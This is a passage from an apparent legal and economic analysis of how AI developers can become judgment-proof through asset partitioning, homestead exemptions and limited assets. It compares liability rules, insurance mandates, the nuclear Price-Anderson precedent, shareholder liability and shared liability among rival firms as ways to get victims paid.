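Founders often have an indemnity, a promise by the company to cover damages and legal costs from their work. Delaware allows this if the founder acted in good faith and reasonably believed he was serving the company's interests. An indemnity protects the founder's savings, but it adds nothing to the total available to victims, because the money comes from the company. If the company is bankrupt, the promise may be worth very little. Directors' and officers' insurance brings in outside money, but it usually excludes claims for bodily injury.

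### Entail, homestead and partition compared

| | Entail | Homestead exemption | Corporate partition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | The heirs, and the holder during his life | A person who owns and lives in the home, and usually the family | Shareholders and other companies in the group |
| Which assets | Mainly land | A home and some land around it | Almost anything, including weights and chips |
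| Ceiling | None | Varies by state; Texas and Florida limit area but not value | None |
| What the owner gives up | The right to sell the land outright or leave it by will | Very little, though a spouse must usually consent to a sale | Very little control, but each company needs its own accounts and contracts |
| What notice creditors get | Deeds and wills, if they can see them | The debtor lives there, and may have recorded a claim | The company's name, but rarely a public list of what it owns |
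| Exceptions for tort victims | None | Few | Veil piercing, and claims against other companies at fault |
| What happens in bankruptcy | In England, officials could sell a bankrupt trader's entailed land | The debtor keeps the home, within federal limits | The bankrupt company loses everything, but other companies keep their property |

Whether an entail protected land in bankruptcy depended on the holder's occupation. Until 1861 only traders could go bankrupt in England, so a merchant might lose entailed land that a gentleman living on his rents would have kept.

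Creditors can learn about a homestead more easily than about an asset partition. In Florida, an owner can record a written statement describing the home, according to ELFA's *Homestead Exemption*. By contrast, even those suing OpenAI give conflicting descriptions of its structure. Tech Justice Law treats OpenAI Group PBC as the new name of OpenAI OpCo, while the Florida Attorney General lists them as two separate companies in the state's suit.

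### What the old and new shields have in common

The closest historical parallel to a partitioned AI group is probably a settled estate. A life tenant lived on the estate without owning it outright, much as the service company uses weights that belong to the model company. In both cases a victim can take only the life interest or the license, because the valuable property belongs to someone else. LoPucki predicted that judgment-proofing would produce "entities that own things and entities that do things," but the comparison with settled estates is an inference that he did not make.

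A homestead is more like land that an Englishman owned in fee simple. The debtor owns the property outright, but the law prevents creditors from taking it. A legislature could therefore help victims by repealing a homestead exemption, but repeal would not let them collect from model weights that belong to another company.

The people who argued over entails, homesteads and partitioning were also thinking mainly about lenders and suppliers. Texas is an exception, because its veil-piercing law favors tort victims over contract creditors. In 1986 its Supreme Court made it easier to pierce the corporate veil. In 1989 the legislature responded by requiring creditors with contract claims to prove actual fraud, meaning dishonesty or an intent to deceive. Lehrmann describes this limit as covering a company's contractual obligations and related matters, so a stranger injured by an AI agent should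 still be able to pierce the veil without proving actual fraud. But Texas does not let anyone pierce it merely because the owners neglected corporate formalities.

### What the owner has to give up

A landowner who kept his entail was protected from his creditors, but the entail also restricted what he could do with the land. The investors in the AI group face no comparable restriction, because they can sell the model company, replace its directors or borrow against the weights whenever they like.

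An owner gives up less for a homestead exemption, but the exemption is limited by its social purpose of keeping a family housed. In *Overstreet v. Tubin* (1951), the Florida Supreme Court explained that because the state put no limit on a homestead's value, its courts exempted only the part of a building that the owner occupied. An owner can also lose the house because of the limit on area. Alper Law's *Florida Homestead Property Scope Case Law* describes the 1999 case of a debtor with 1.3 acres in Palm Beach, where the limit was half an acre. Zoning rules barred dividing the lot, so the whole property was sold and the debtor kept only an exempt share of the money. A company that shields its assets faces no similar rule limiting it to the computers it needs.

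A company also doesn't get the fresh start that an individual gets in bankruptcy. LoPucki notes that a bankrupt person keeps exempt property and future earnings, whereas an insolvent company keeps nothing from its creditors. But the company's engineers can start work elsewhere the next day, and creditors have no claim on the engineers' knowledge.

Liability insurance is another difference, and it may be the most important one for accidents of ordinary size. Eighteenth-century landowners could not buy it; insurers began to sell it widely only in the late nineteenth century. Entails and exemptions reduce what a victim can collect from the defendant, but a policy lets the victim collect from the insurer as well. A victim may therefore recover more from a Texan with an exempt mansion and a $1 million policy than from a poor defendant with neither.

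Even a lone publisher may have some insurance. Homeowners' policies usually pay for accidental injuries to other people but exclude business activities. Someone who gave model weights away could argue that this was a hobby, though insurers would probably dispute it and some policies may exclude AI. Insurance does much less to distinguish a frontier developer from a landowner, because the developer's coverage is so small compared with the harm it might cause.

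### A group with its weights and chips elsewhere

The comparison with landed estates is strongest for a group that holds its model weights and chips outside the company that sells its products. A complaint from Tech Justice Law alleges a similar arrangement at OpenAI, where OpenAI Holdings owns the model and another company built and sold it. This doesn't show that the seller is poor. The complaint identifies OpenAI Group PBC as the seller and values Microsoft's 27 percent stake in it at about $135 billion, which implies a total value of about $500 billion. In the hypothetical group, the company that sells the agent has only $30 million.

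The comparison is also weaker if the company that owns the model weights trained the model, because that company may have been negligent, while the heir to a settled estate had injured nobody. It works better if the company has no staff and merely holds the weights.

A company that owns the chips is usually harder to hold liable, but Garcia's case against Google shows how victims might try. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let her aiding-and-abetting claim proceed partly because she alleged that Google had tailored its computing services to the start-up. Routine business services would not have been enough, and she also had to allege that Google actually knew about the wrongdoing.

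A chip company created to serve a single AI developer could therefore be easier to sue than a cloud provider that rents computers to anyone, though this is an inference from one early ruling. The chip company would still have a good defense if it knew nothing about the model's defects.

### A developer too small for the harm

The comparison fails for a developer who has too few assets to cover the harm. Suppose a programmer in Texas owns a $600,000 house and has $50,000 in savings. He publishes a model, and a court finds that his negligence caused $30 million of harm. His victims can collect the $50,000 but not the house, which Texas law exempts. Even if Texas abolished every exemption, they would get only $650,000, or about 2% of the harm.

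One test of the comparison is how much of the unpaid damages victims could collect if the shield disappeared. The table applies this test to the invented defendants and to Alex Jones, ignoring insurance and legal costs.

| Defendant | Unpaid | Collectible without the shield | Share of unpaid amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| English landowner with an £8,000 entailed estate | £2,800 | £2,800 | 100% |
| AI group, $200 million in damages | $170 million | $170 million | 100% |
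| AI group, $2 billion in damages | $1.97 billion | $700 million | 36% |
| Lone publisher, $30 million in damages | $29.95 million | $600,000 | 2% |
| Alex Jones, Connecticut judgment | $1.25 billion | $2.6 million (his house) | 0.2% |

The same AI group can therefore resemble a landed estate after one accident and a poor defendant after a larger one.

LoPucki argues that liability fails for two reasons. The law lets people without wealth do things that can injure others, and it has no good way of deciding whose wealth should pay for the harm. The lone publisher is an example of the first problem, since he doesn't have enough wealth to pay for the risks he takes. His closest counterpart in eighteenth-century England would be a landless laborer who carelessly burned down a neighbor's barn. The landowner and the AI group with $200 million in damages are examples of the second problem.

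## Does being judgment-proof make developers less careful?

The lone publisher in Texas loses his $50,000 in savings whether his model causes $30 million of harm or $300 million, so he may see little reason to spend another $20,000 on testing. Economists have studied this problem in theory since the 1980s and later measured it in polluting industries. They have plenty of theory about AI developers but almost no data.

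### Shavell's model

In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) imagines an injurer who takes care at cost x. An accident happens with probability p(x), which falls as the injurer takes more care. The accident causes harm h, and the injurer has assets y.

Society does best when the injurer minimizes x + p(x)h, the cost of care plus the expected harm. Under strict liability, an injurer rich enough to pay for everything would minimize the same sum. One who cannot pay more than y minimizes this instead:

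x + p(x) × (the smaller of h and y)

Someone with $30,000 therefore treats a liability of $100,000 like a liability of $30,000. A precaution that costs $1 and prevents $1.50 of expected harm is worth taking, but it saves him only 45 cents, because he would pay only 30% of the harm, so he skips it. The further his assets fall below the harm he could cause, the less care he takes, and if they are low enough he takes none.

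A negligence rule can lead injurers to take adequate care even when they have too few assets for strict liability to do so. Under strict liability, more care only makes the injurer less likely to have to pay. Under negligence, an injurer who takes the required care owes nothing even if the accident happens, so his total cost is just the cost of care, x. He may find this cheaper than risking everything he owns, even if he owns much less than the harm, h.

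He has less incentive to buy insurance for the same reason. If he has $30,000 and buys $100,000 of cover, 70% of his premium goes toward losses he would never have had to pay. This is one argument for making insurance compulsory.

### A $100 billion accident

Suppose a developer's new model might cause a single $100 billion accident. With no special care, the risk is 2 percent. Spending $200 million on safety cuts it to 1 percent, and spending $600 million cuts it to 0.5 percent. The table shows what each choice costs society and two firms, in millions of dollars. Under negligence, the law requires the developer to spend $600 million.

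| Care | Risk | Society | $50 billion firm, strict liability | $50 billion firm, negligence | $10 billion firm, strict liability | $10 billion firm, negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 200 | 200 |
| 200 | 1% | 1,200 | 700 | 700 | 300 | 300 |
| 600 | 0.5% | 1,100 | 850 | 600 | 650 | 600 |

The highest level of care is best for society. Under strict liability, the $50 billion firm stops at the middle level. Moving to the highest level would cost another $400 million and cut its risk by half a percentage point. Because the firm can lose at most $50 billion, that reduction saves it only $250 million. Under negligence, it spends the full $600 million on the highest level, since that frees it from liability. The $10 billion firm spends nothing under either rule, because its expected loss without any care is $200 million and even the cheaper precaution costs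 that much.

With these numbers, a firm takes full care under strict liability only if it has more than $80 billion, but under negligence it needs only $40 billion. The choice of rule affects only firms between those two figures. Under either rule, a richer firm takes full care and a poorer one falls short by the same amount. Anthropic, with an estimated $210 billion in cash, would have reason to take full care against this accident under both rules.

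*Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) calls AI legal services a classic judgment-proof problem, because many of the companies that sell them are young and have limited funds.

### Ramakrishnan's case for negligence

Ramakrishnan uses Shavell's point to argue that courts should hold AI developers to a negligence rule. In his example, a developer with less than $1 trillion can release a model cautiously, with a 1 percent risk of causing $1 trillion of damage, or more profitably, with a 1 percent risk of causing $5 trillion. Under strict liability, either disaster would cost the developer everything, so it has no reason to be cautious. Under a negligence rule, a jury might clear the developer because it was cautious. He adds that a negligence rule gives a company's general counsel more influence, because counsel can tell management that following best practice offers some protection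 from ruin.

The theory supports him on this example. In *Judgment Proofness under Four Different Precaution Technologies*, Dari Mattiacci and de Geest (2003) distinguish care that prevents accidents, such as a ship's navigation equipment, from care that limits the damage, such as its lifeboats. An AI developer might limit the damage by releasing a model to a few customers before everyone else. Under strict liability, a firm gains nothing from limiting the damage if the accident would bankrupt it anyway, so it takes either the right amount of this care or none. A negligence rule makes the right amount worthwhile for firms with far fewer assets.

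Suppose the developer in Ramakrishnan's example has $300 billion, and the cautious release would cost it $2 billion in profits. Under strict liability, its expected loss is $3 billion whichever release it chooses, so it takes the bigger risk to keep the $2 billion. It would need $1.2 trillion before the cautious release made financial sense. Under negligence, it chooses the cautious release because giving up $2 billion in profits is better than an expected loss of $3 billion.

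But this assumes that a jury would always clear the cautious developer, even after $1 trillion of damage. If a jury would certainly find the developer liable for the riskier release, caution is worth $2 billion to the firm only if it then has more than a two-in-three chance of winning its case. If caution cost $100 million, the threshold would fall to one in thirty. Ramakrishnan thinks even a modest improvement in the odds gives developers a strong incentive to be careful, which is true when precautions are cheap but much less so when they are expensive.

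A second example, in one of Ramakrishnan's footnotes, has the same problem. A developer with $5 billion has a 2 percent risk of causing a $200 billion catastrophe if it takes no precautions. A basic safety regime costs $10 million and cuts the risk to 1 percent, an advanced one costs $50 million and cuts it to 0.5 percent, and a comprehensive one costs $200 million and cuts it to 0.1 percent. Ramakrishnan writes that negligence gives the firm a significant incentive to adopt the advanced and comprehensive regimes.

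In Shavell's model, that is right for the advanced regime and wrong for the comprehensive one. With no precautions, the firm's expected loss is 2 percent of $5 billion, or $100 million, so it will not pay $200 million to avoid it. If courts demanded the comprehensive regime, which is best for society, the firm would adopt only the basic one and risk being sued, at a total expected cost of $60 million. If courts demanded only the advanced regime, the firm would comply for $50 million, and so would take more care than it would under the stricter standard.

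### When does negligence lose its advantage?

Negligence liability encourages care only if courts can tell whether a developer was careful enough. In the $100 billion example, the $50 billion firm spends $600 million because it expects to lose in court if it spends less. If juries wrongly cleared more than one in five firms at the middle level of care, the firm would do better to stay at that level. That error rate seems quite possible for AI, because experts disagree about how much testing is enough and the developer holds most of the evidence. Ramakrishnan warns that the prospect of lawsuits can also discourage developers from investigating risks, because their findings may help a plaintiff.

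Causation is a more serious problem. A negligent firm can avoid paying by showing that the accident would have happened even if it had been careful. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, point out that Shavell's model ignores this defense and that the defense can eliminate negligence's advantage.

In the $100 billion example, the middle level of care leaves a 1 percent risk and full care leaves 0.5 percent, so half of the accidents at the middle level would have happened even with full care. If the $50 billion firm pays only for the other half, its expected liability falls from $500 million to $250 million. The middle level then costs it $450 million in total, less than the $600 million for full care, so it stops at the middle level, as it would under strict liability. It would again take full care only if it had more than $80 billion.

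The defense is weaker when care limits the damage. If Ramakrishnan's developer causes $5 trillion of harm and can show that $1 trillion was unavoidable, it still owes $4 trillion, far more than it has. The causation objection is therefore weaker against his main example than against his footnote.

Shavell also treats care as effort, such as a driver's attention, which doesn't reduce the injurer's assets. An AI developer mostly pays for care with money, which reduces the assets victims could later collect. Miceli and Segerson (2002), in *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers*, build on an observation by the economist T. R. Beard that paying for care this way makes it cheaper for a firm that may go bankrupt. If a start-up has a 40 percent chance of losing everything to a lawsuit, a dollar spent on safety costs it 60 cents on average, because there was a 40 percent chance that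 the dollar would have gone to victims anyway. Such a firm might take too much care under strict liability. A firm with little more than the cost of a trial might spend money on safety until it had too little left to be worth suing.

Miceli and Segerson find that negligence still produces the right level of care over a wider range of assets than strict liability does. MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, finds instead that firms which pay for care in money take more of it under strict liability than under negligence. The disagreement comes largely from how the papers treat causation. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan explain that MacMinn assumes negligent firms aren't liable for accidents that care would not have prevented, which makes them less likely to pay damages and so shrinks the discount on care.

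But the discount hardly matters for rare catastrophes. At a 1 percent risk, a dollar of care costs the firm 99 cents. In the $100 billion example, a firm under strict liability needs $80 billion before it takes full care, or $79.8 billion if it pays for care out of the same assets. Under negligence with the causation defense, it needs $80.2 billion. MacMinn's result could matter for a start-up that expects to be sued, but it gives little reason to prefer strict liability for rare disasters at large firms.

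### Should the developer release the model at all?

A developer can also reduce risk by doing less. In the $100 billion example, the total cost is $1.1 billion even with the best care, so the developer should release the model only if the benefits exceed that. The $50 billion firm will release it if the benefits exceed $600 million under negligence, because it does not pay for the harm that remains after it has taken care, or $700 million under strict liability. A model worth $800 million would go ahead under both rules, although society would be better off without it. The $10 billion firm would release a model worth only $250 million.

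Economists usually count this as an advantage of strict liability, since a firm that can pay has to weigh all the harm it causes. The advantage shrinks as the firm's assets fall, and in this example it is only $100 million. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), which compares AI with nuclear power, argues that very large liability would mainly lead developers to do less and would make them only slightly more careful. In Shavell's model, it would have neither effect once it exceeded what the firm could pay.

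Weil has argued that negligence cannot deal with AI behavior that nobody knows how to prevent, because a court cannot identify a precaution the developer failed to take. Ramakrishnan answers that releasing a dangerous model can itself be negligent. He cites *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), in which a Pennsylvania court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. He also found no case in which an AI developer had defended itself by claiming that its model's dangerous behavior was impossible to predict or prevent. The developers had all said they took reasonable precautions.

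If courts follow Ramakrishnan, negligence would stop some releases that Shavell's model allows. But a jury would have to weigh a whole product's benefits against its risks, which is harder than deciding whether a firm skipped a standard test.

### What happened when parent companies gained protection

The best evidence on whether judgment-proof firms take less care comes from research on pollution. Before the 1998 *Bestfoods* ruling, federal appeals courts disagreed about when a parent company had to pay to clean up a subsidiary's site. Courts in seven regions could hold a parent liable if it controlled the subsidiary or had the power to do so, while courts in the other four required the government to pierce the corporate veil. *Bestfoods* ruled out liability based on control alone, so it gave parents new protection in the seven regions and changed little in the other four.

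Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, used this difference as a natural experiment. They tracked the factories of 6,953 parent companies from 1994 to 2003, using the factories' reports to the Environmental Protection Agency on the toxic chemicals they release. They compared factories in the two groups of regions, allowing for differences between parent companies and between chemicals. In the five years after the ruling, factories whose parents had gained protection increased their ground pollution by 5 to 9 percent relative to the others.

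Akey and Appel found no significant change in the factories' output or employment, so higher production does not appear to explain the increase in pollution. The factories did become 15 to 17 percent less likely to change their production processes to reduce pollution, for instance by modifying equipment. They did not cut back on improvements to operating practices, such as better record keeping.

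The increase in pollution came mainly from subsidiaries in poor financial health. This strongly supports Shavell's theory, because a parent's liability matters only when the subsidiary cannot pay. Investors also seem to have understood that *Bestfoods* could affect parent companies' liability. Around the time the Court heard arguments in the case, shares in the most exposed parents gained about 1 percent more than expected.

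The study relies on emissions that factories report themselves, although the agency audits them and can fine them for false reports. The companies also remained subject to other pollution laws, which probably kept the effect small. Ramakrishnan describes the regulation of foundation models before release as "anemic," so AI developers who gained similar protection might cut back on care by more than 5 to 9 percent. But they might also cut back by less, because an AI accident may become public within hours, whereas pollution can stay hidden for decades and a factory manager may expect to have left before anyone finds it.

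A later ruling, the 2008 *Apex Oil* decision, had the opposite effect. It made it harder for companies to use Chapter 11 to shed certain pollution cleanup duties. *Environmental Liabilities, Creditors, and Corporate Pollution* (2022) compares factories that had released a lot of the affected pollutants with those that had not, and companies close to default with safer ones. According to *Environmental Liabilities, Borrowing Costs, and Pollution Prevention Activities*, financially stressed companies with these duties paid more to borrow after the ruling, did more to prevent pollution and reduced their emissions.

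Heavy polluters close to bankruptcy cut their toxic releases by 19.48 percent of the group's average. Laura Starks, who reviewed the research, asked whether such a large drop was plausible. The decision came just before the worst of the financial crisis, and soon afterward a new administration began enforcing pollution rules more strictly. Either the crisis or the stricter enforcement could have reduced releases at the same companies.

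Strict liability seems to make polluters more careful overall. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* found that state strict liability laws made toxic releases less frequent and less severe, though the effect varied with firm size.

Some large companies may avoid liability by putting their riskiest work in subsidiaries. The Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries* describes research by Lee and Bansal on 7,400 businesses belonging to the 67 largest American chemical groups. However, *Liability and organizational choice* argues that a nearly insolvent contractor takes too little care, and that the extra accidents may cost the company that hired it more than it saved. A frontier laboratory runs a similar risk if it lets a careless start-up sell its model, since the victims may sue the laboratory too.

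### What a valuable company has to lose

A company can be nearly judgment-proof against a large claim and still have good reason to avoid causing harm, because its owners can lose value that victims cannot collect. Anthropic's shareholders, for example, could lose its market value of about $1.75 trillion. Shavell's y is therefore the property victims could seize when the question is how much they would receive, but when the question is how careful the company will be, it is everything the owners would lose if the company failed, including profits it has not yet earned.

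By this measure, a leading developer has ample reason to prevent a $100 billion accident, but for a catastrophe on the scale of the coronavirus pandemic, the incentive weakens relative to the harm. A precaution that cut the risk of a $16 trillion loss by a tenth of a percentage point would be worth $16 billion to society. It would be worth only $1.75 billion to shareholders with $1.75 trillion at stake, so they would turn it down if it cost $5 billion.

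Partitioning can reduce what the owners stand to lose. In the hypothetical AI group, a precaution that cut the risk of the $200 million accident by one percentage point would prevent $2 million of expected harm, but only $300,000 of expected loss to the service company's assets. The investors would probably spend more than $300,000 because they would want to keep the service company, their best customer, in business, but they would spend less if they could quickly replace it.

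Managers and owners may also see the risks differently. Akey and Appel found that pollution rose most at companies whose executives' pay increased when the share price became more volatile, and at companies that were close to financial distress or already had environmental liabilities. Stock options tie pay to volatility in this way, because the holder gains if the share price soars and loses at most the option if it collapses. An AI start-up that is running out of money and pays its staff in options therefore resembles the companies where pollution rose most. But this is an inference from evidence about pollution, and an AI founder who fears a catastrophe for more than financial reasons may behave very differently.

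Concern for its reputation also gives a company reason to be careful, even if it could not pay a judgment. Ramakrishnan quotes a summary of several studies that found the reputational damage from a lawsuit deters companies more than the money they might lose. He thinks negligence suits are especially good at deterring companies this way, because the plaintiffs have to find out what the company did wrong and publicize it.

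Stock-market evidence on how much bad publicity costs companies is mixed. Muktadir-Al-Mukit (2026) examined 44,859 news items about corporate misconduct and found losses in market value of up to $89.78 million, with stronger reactions when influential media reported the story. *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, by Marechal, Celeny and colleagues, found no statistically significant loss across the market from incidents between 2012 and 2022 after correcting for biases in earlier methods. Even a loss of $89.78 million is less than half the cost of the middle level of care in the $100 billion example. A lone publisher or a start-up that can relaunch under a new name has less reputation to lose.

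### What has anyone measured for AI firms?

The nearest study of AI concerns companies that use it. *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) looked at five American firms and found that their shares lost an average of 21 percent in the short term after AI incidents. The sample is small, and the losses may partly reflect other bad news. The study also shows only how investors reacted, not whether the firms then became more careful.

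No published study appears to have tested whether AI developers with fewer assets take less care. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) applies the theory to frontier AI, but its evidence that judgment-proof firms behave differently comes from environmental research.

A study like Akey and Appel's would be hard to do for AI. They had thousands of companies, a standard measure of pollution, and a ruling that changed the law in only some regions. There are only a handful of frontier developers, and each releases the same model nationwide. California and New York now require these developers to disclose their safety protocols, but the protocols don't show how much a company spends on safety or whether the spending works. There are enough small developers to compare, and the theory predicts that they take the least care, but they publish less about what they do than larger ones.

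## Which laws would make payment to victims more certain?

Character.AI settled lawsuits with five families in January 2026. By mid-October it had filed for bankruptcy, according to Kahn's *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (2026). People with later claims will probably have to share what is left with the company's other creditors. Scholars and campaigners have proposed laws that would bring in money from outside such a company, move its victims ahead of its lenders, or let victims collect from its owners or competitors.

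### Compulsory insurance or minimum assets

A financial responsibility rule requires a firm to hold insurance, a bond or minimum assets before it may do something risky. American states already impose such rules on drivers and on companies that transport hazardous waste.

Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, imagines someone with $100,000 who has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 million of harm. The expected harm is $10,000, but his expected liability is only $1,000, because he cannot pay more than he has. If the law makes him buy $500,000 of liability insurance, he pays a premium of about $5,000, so he has to take much more of the harm into account when he decides whether to go ahead.

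Insurance can also make him more careful if the insurer can observe his precautions. Cutting the risk by a tenth of a percentage point saves him $100 in expected losses without insurance and $500 in premiums with it. If the insurer can't observe his precautions, insurance makes him less careful because his premium stays the same whatever he does. Shavell finds that a minimum-asset rule may then work better. The rule keeps out the people with the least to lose, though it doesn't make anyone more careful.

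Compulsory insurance helps victims in all three situations that could leave them unpaid. The insurer pays even if the law exempts the defendant's house, another company owns the valuable property, or the defendant is poor. If the law had required the service company in the invented AI group to carry $200 million of suitable cover, its victims could have collected everything they were owed without seizing the model weights. A minimum-asset rule is less reliable, because the company might lose the money before the accident or pledge it to a bank.

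Shavell's main objection is that both rules exclude some people whose activities do more good than harm. In his model, the best asset minimum is therefore always lower than the harm a person might cause, and the best insurance requirement may be lower too.

### Bonds for Texas oil producers

The best evidence on such rules comes from oil and gas. A producer must plug its wells when they run dry, because unplugged wells may pollute groundwater. A small producer could avoid the cost by going bankrupt and leaving the wells to the state.

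In the early 2000s Texas began to require every oil and gas producer to post a bond, under which another company promises to pay the state if the producer does not. A producer could cover all its wells with a single bond of $25,000 to $250,000, depending on how many it had. Each producer had to comply when its annual permit came up for renewal, so some did so months before others for reasons unrelated to their safety records. Judson Boomhower used this staggered start to measure the rule's effects in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019).

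About 6 percent of producers left the market immediately. They were mostly small and were more likely than others to have poor environmental records. Among those that stayed, the smallest 80 percent cut their oil production by about 4 percent on average, while the largest 20 percent did not change theirs. Larger firms with better records took over most of the lost production, and pollution problems fell sharply.

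This is good evidence that financial responsibility rules can change how firms behave. It is weaker evidence that they get injured people paid, because the bonds protected the state against cleanup costs. A bonding company can also estimate the cost of plugging a well fairly accurately, but nobody can do that for an AI disaster.

### An insurance law for frontier developers

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, by Cristian Trout of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, compares two ways of writing an insurance law for AI. His employer arranges AI insurance and might profit from either version, though it did not fund the research.

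Trout expects little from a law that requires many developers and users to carry about $100 million of insurance but lets insurers exclude catastrophes. Insurers would compete on price and learn about the risk only as claims came in. Google and Microsoft would insure themselves through captives, which are in-house insurers that add no outside money.

He would instead require cover only from the few developers at the frontier, and only for specified catastrophes, such as the failure of critical infrastructure. Each would need at least $2 billion of cover from a highly rated insurer that is not a captive. Insurers told him that a few of them might sell a few hundred million dollars of such cover, for a premium of 6 to 10 percent of the limit. He expects nobody to sell much more than $500 million. The government would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer that its customers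 own, and threaten to make the insurance industry provide the cover if the developers refused.

At an annual premium of 10 percent, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year, slightly more than one day of Anthropic's recent revenue. Finding a seller would be much harder than paying the premium.

Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, are skeptical of the whole approach. According to Trout, they argue from the record of cyber insurers that insurers would struggle to price the risk of a particular AI company. He largely concedes this but replies that insurers can refuse cover to developers that skip basic precautions and charge more to those that operate on a larger scale. His own case studies give reason for some caution, because although insurers have priced nuclear accidents fairly well, the terrorist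 attacks of 2001 and the long shutdowns of the coronavirus pandemic surprised them.

Liability insurance also pays only what the policyholder owes. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, warned the state's advisers that insurance probably won't work without liability. Under a negligence rule, an insurer can save money by helping a developer win in court, which doesn't improve safety. Trout therefore prefers to combine insurance with strict liability.

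### The nuclear precedent

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 combines compulsory insurance with a shared fund. The operator of a large nuclear plant must carry $500 million of private liability insurance. If an accident costs more, every US operator contributes up to about $158 million per reactor, plus a possible 5 percent surcharge. With around 95 reactors, the insurance and the fund together provide roughly $16 billion. Liability is capped at that amount, and Congress has promised to consider how to compensate victims for the rest.

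*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, an earlier paper by Trout, would adapt this system to AI. A frontier developer would be strictly liable for a catastrophe, and no other company would be liable for it. The developer would have to hold insurance, and the law would cap what it owed. Because insurers would need to cover only the developer, they could offer it more coverage.

Capped liability backed by insurance mainly helps when a developer has too little property to pay victims, and it works even if the developer has put its assets in another company. A cap would leave the victims of the worst accidents partly unpaid. Trout argues that bankruptcy already limits what a developer pays, so victims gain if the cap is well above what the developer could afford and insurance backs payment up to the cap. He doubts that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers more careful.

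By November 2026 Anthropic had an estimated $210 billion in cash, so a $200 billion cap would already protect some of its money from victims' claims. The law would need to raise the cap as developers grew richer.

An AI fund would also have far fewer contributors than the nuclear industry's. Five developers on the same terms would provide about $1.3 billion in total. If only the developer were liable, a victim like Megan Garcia could not sue a richer company such as Google, which would be a fair exchange only if the developer's insurance were large enough.

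### Making shareholders pay

*Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (Hansmann and Kraakman, 1991) proposes abolishing limited liability for torts but keeping it for contracts. Each shareholder would owe part of the unpaid damages, in proportion to its stake in the company. In the AI group, an investor with 40 percent of the service company would owe $68 million of the $170 million shortfall.

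This would directly counter asset partitioning, because owners could no longer protect themselves by dividing a business into separate companies. Hansmann and Kraakman thought the problem was already serious in 1991. They cite Philip Morris, which said it had created its holding company "to better insulate each business" from the others' liabilities, and Shell, which planned after the *Exxon Valdez* spill to have contractors carry its crude oil.

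The burden on shareholders of a company as large as Anthropic would depend on the size of the disaster. If Anthropic owed $400 billion and could pay $210 billion, someone who had held $1,000 of its shares, valued at the price on its first day of trading, would owe about $109. After a $16 trillion disaster, the same person would owe about $9,000.

The strongest objection to making shareholders personally liable came from the law professor Joseph Grundfest, who argued in 1992 that shares would move to investors whom American courts could not make pay. Some shareholders could also go bankrupt and keep their exempt property. Hansmann and Kraakman accept that personal bankruptcy would limit what victims could collect, but note that victims would still gain access to the shareholders' other assets. To stop shareholders from escaping liability by selling at the last minute, they would hold liable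 whoever owned the shares when managers learned that claims were likely, or when victims filed them, if that came first.

Grundfest's objection seems weaker for AI companies whose main shareholders are large American firms. Microsoft, which owns about 27 percent of OpenAI, would owe about 27 percent of any damages OpenAI couldn't pay, and it could hardly disappear to avoid paying.

### Putting victims ahead of lenders

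A law that ranked tort victims above banks would make payment to victims more certain when a company has borrowed against everything it owns. Che and Spier's *Strategic Judgment Proofing* shows why such a law could also make the company less careful.

Suppose an entrepreneur borrows $60 million for a business that will be worth $100 million. There is a 20 percent chance of an accident that causes more than $100 million of harm. If the lender is paid before victims, it always gets its $60 million back. If victims are paid first, the lender gets nothing after an accident, so to break even it must charge $75 million when there is no accident. The table ignores ordinary interest.

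| Ranking | Owner keeps if there is no accident | Victims receive after an accident |
|---|---|---|
| Lender first | $40 million | $40 million |
| Victims first | $25 million | $100 million |
| Lender first for $30 million, then victims | $32.5 million | $70 million |

An owner who stands to lose $25 million has less reason to prevent an accident than one who stands to lose $40 million. But if lenders always rank first, owners borrow too much to shield their assets. Che and Spier therefore prefer a limit on how much debt can rank ahead of victims, with any further debt ranking behind them.

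Ranking victims ahead of other creditors would not help victims of the AI group, because the service company has no lenders and its $30 million already goes to victims. It could help Anthropic's victims a great deal. In the earlier example of a $125 billion disaster, they received 49 percent of what they were owed because suppliers claimed $300 billion from the same cash. If victims ranked ahead of the suppliers, they would be paid in full.

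Companies could avoid such a law by leasing equipment instead of borrowing to buy it. The owner of a leased chip does not need priority because it can take the chip back. Courts can treat a lease as a disguised loan, but a genuine lease would remain outside the law.

Hansmann and Kraakman think that if shareholders had to pay whatever the company couldn't, tort victims could rank lower among the company's creditors than they do now.

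### Making rivals pay

Under Friedman's shared residual liability, if an AI firm caused a catastrophe and could not pay all the damages, other AI firms would pay the rest. He borrows the idea from state guaranty associations, through which insurers pay the claims of a failed insurer's customers. Suppose a laboratory with $10 billion causes a $100 billion disaster, and a formula divides the remaining $90 billion among its four rivals in shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent. They would pay $36 billion, $27 billion, $18 billion and $9 billion.

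Making a laboratory's rivals pay for the harm it causes addresses the case where the laboratory has too little property but its industry has more. It might also make the laboratory careless. Friedman's simplest answer is that rivals pay only after the laboratory has spent everything it has, so its owners would gain nothing. But he thinks it might be better to keep some firms alive, such as one close to a safety breakthrough, so he also considers making rivals pay once damages pass a fixed sum, perhaps as a loan that the laboratory must repay. He adds that firms can already leave victims with losses that the firms cannot afford to pay. Rivals, unlike victims, could respond by negotiating safety standards and audits, for which he suggests an antitrust exemption.

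His formula might weaken that incentive because it would estimate each firm's riskiness from measures such as computing power, model size and AI revenue. These reflect a firm's size better than its carefulness. Rivals could also struggle to pay just when victims needed the money, because a disaster at one laboratory might frighten investors away from the whole industry.

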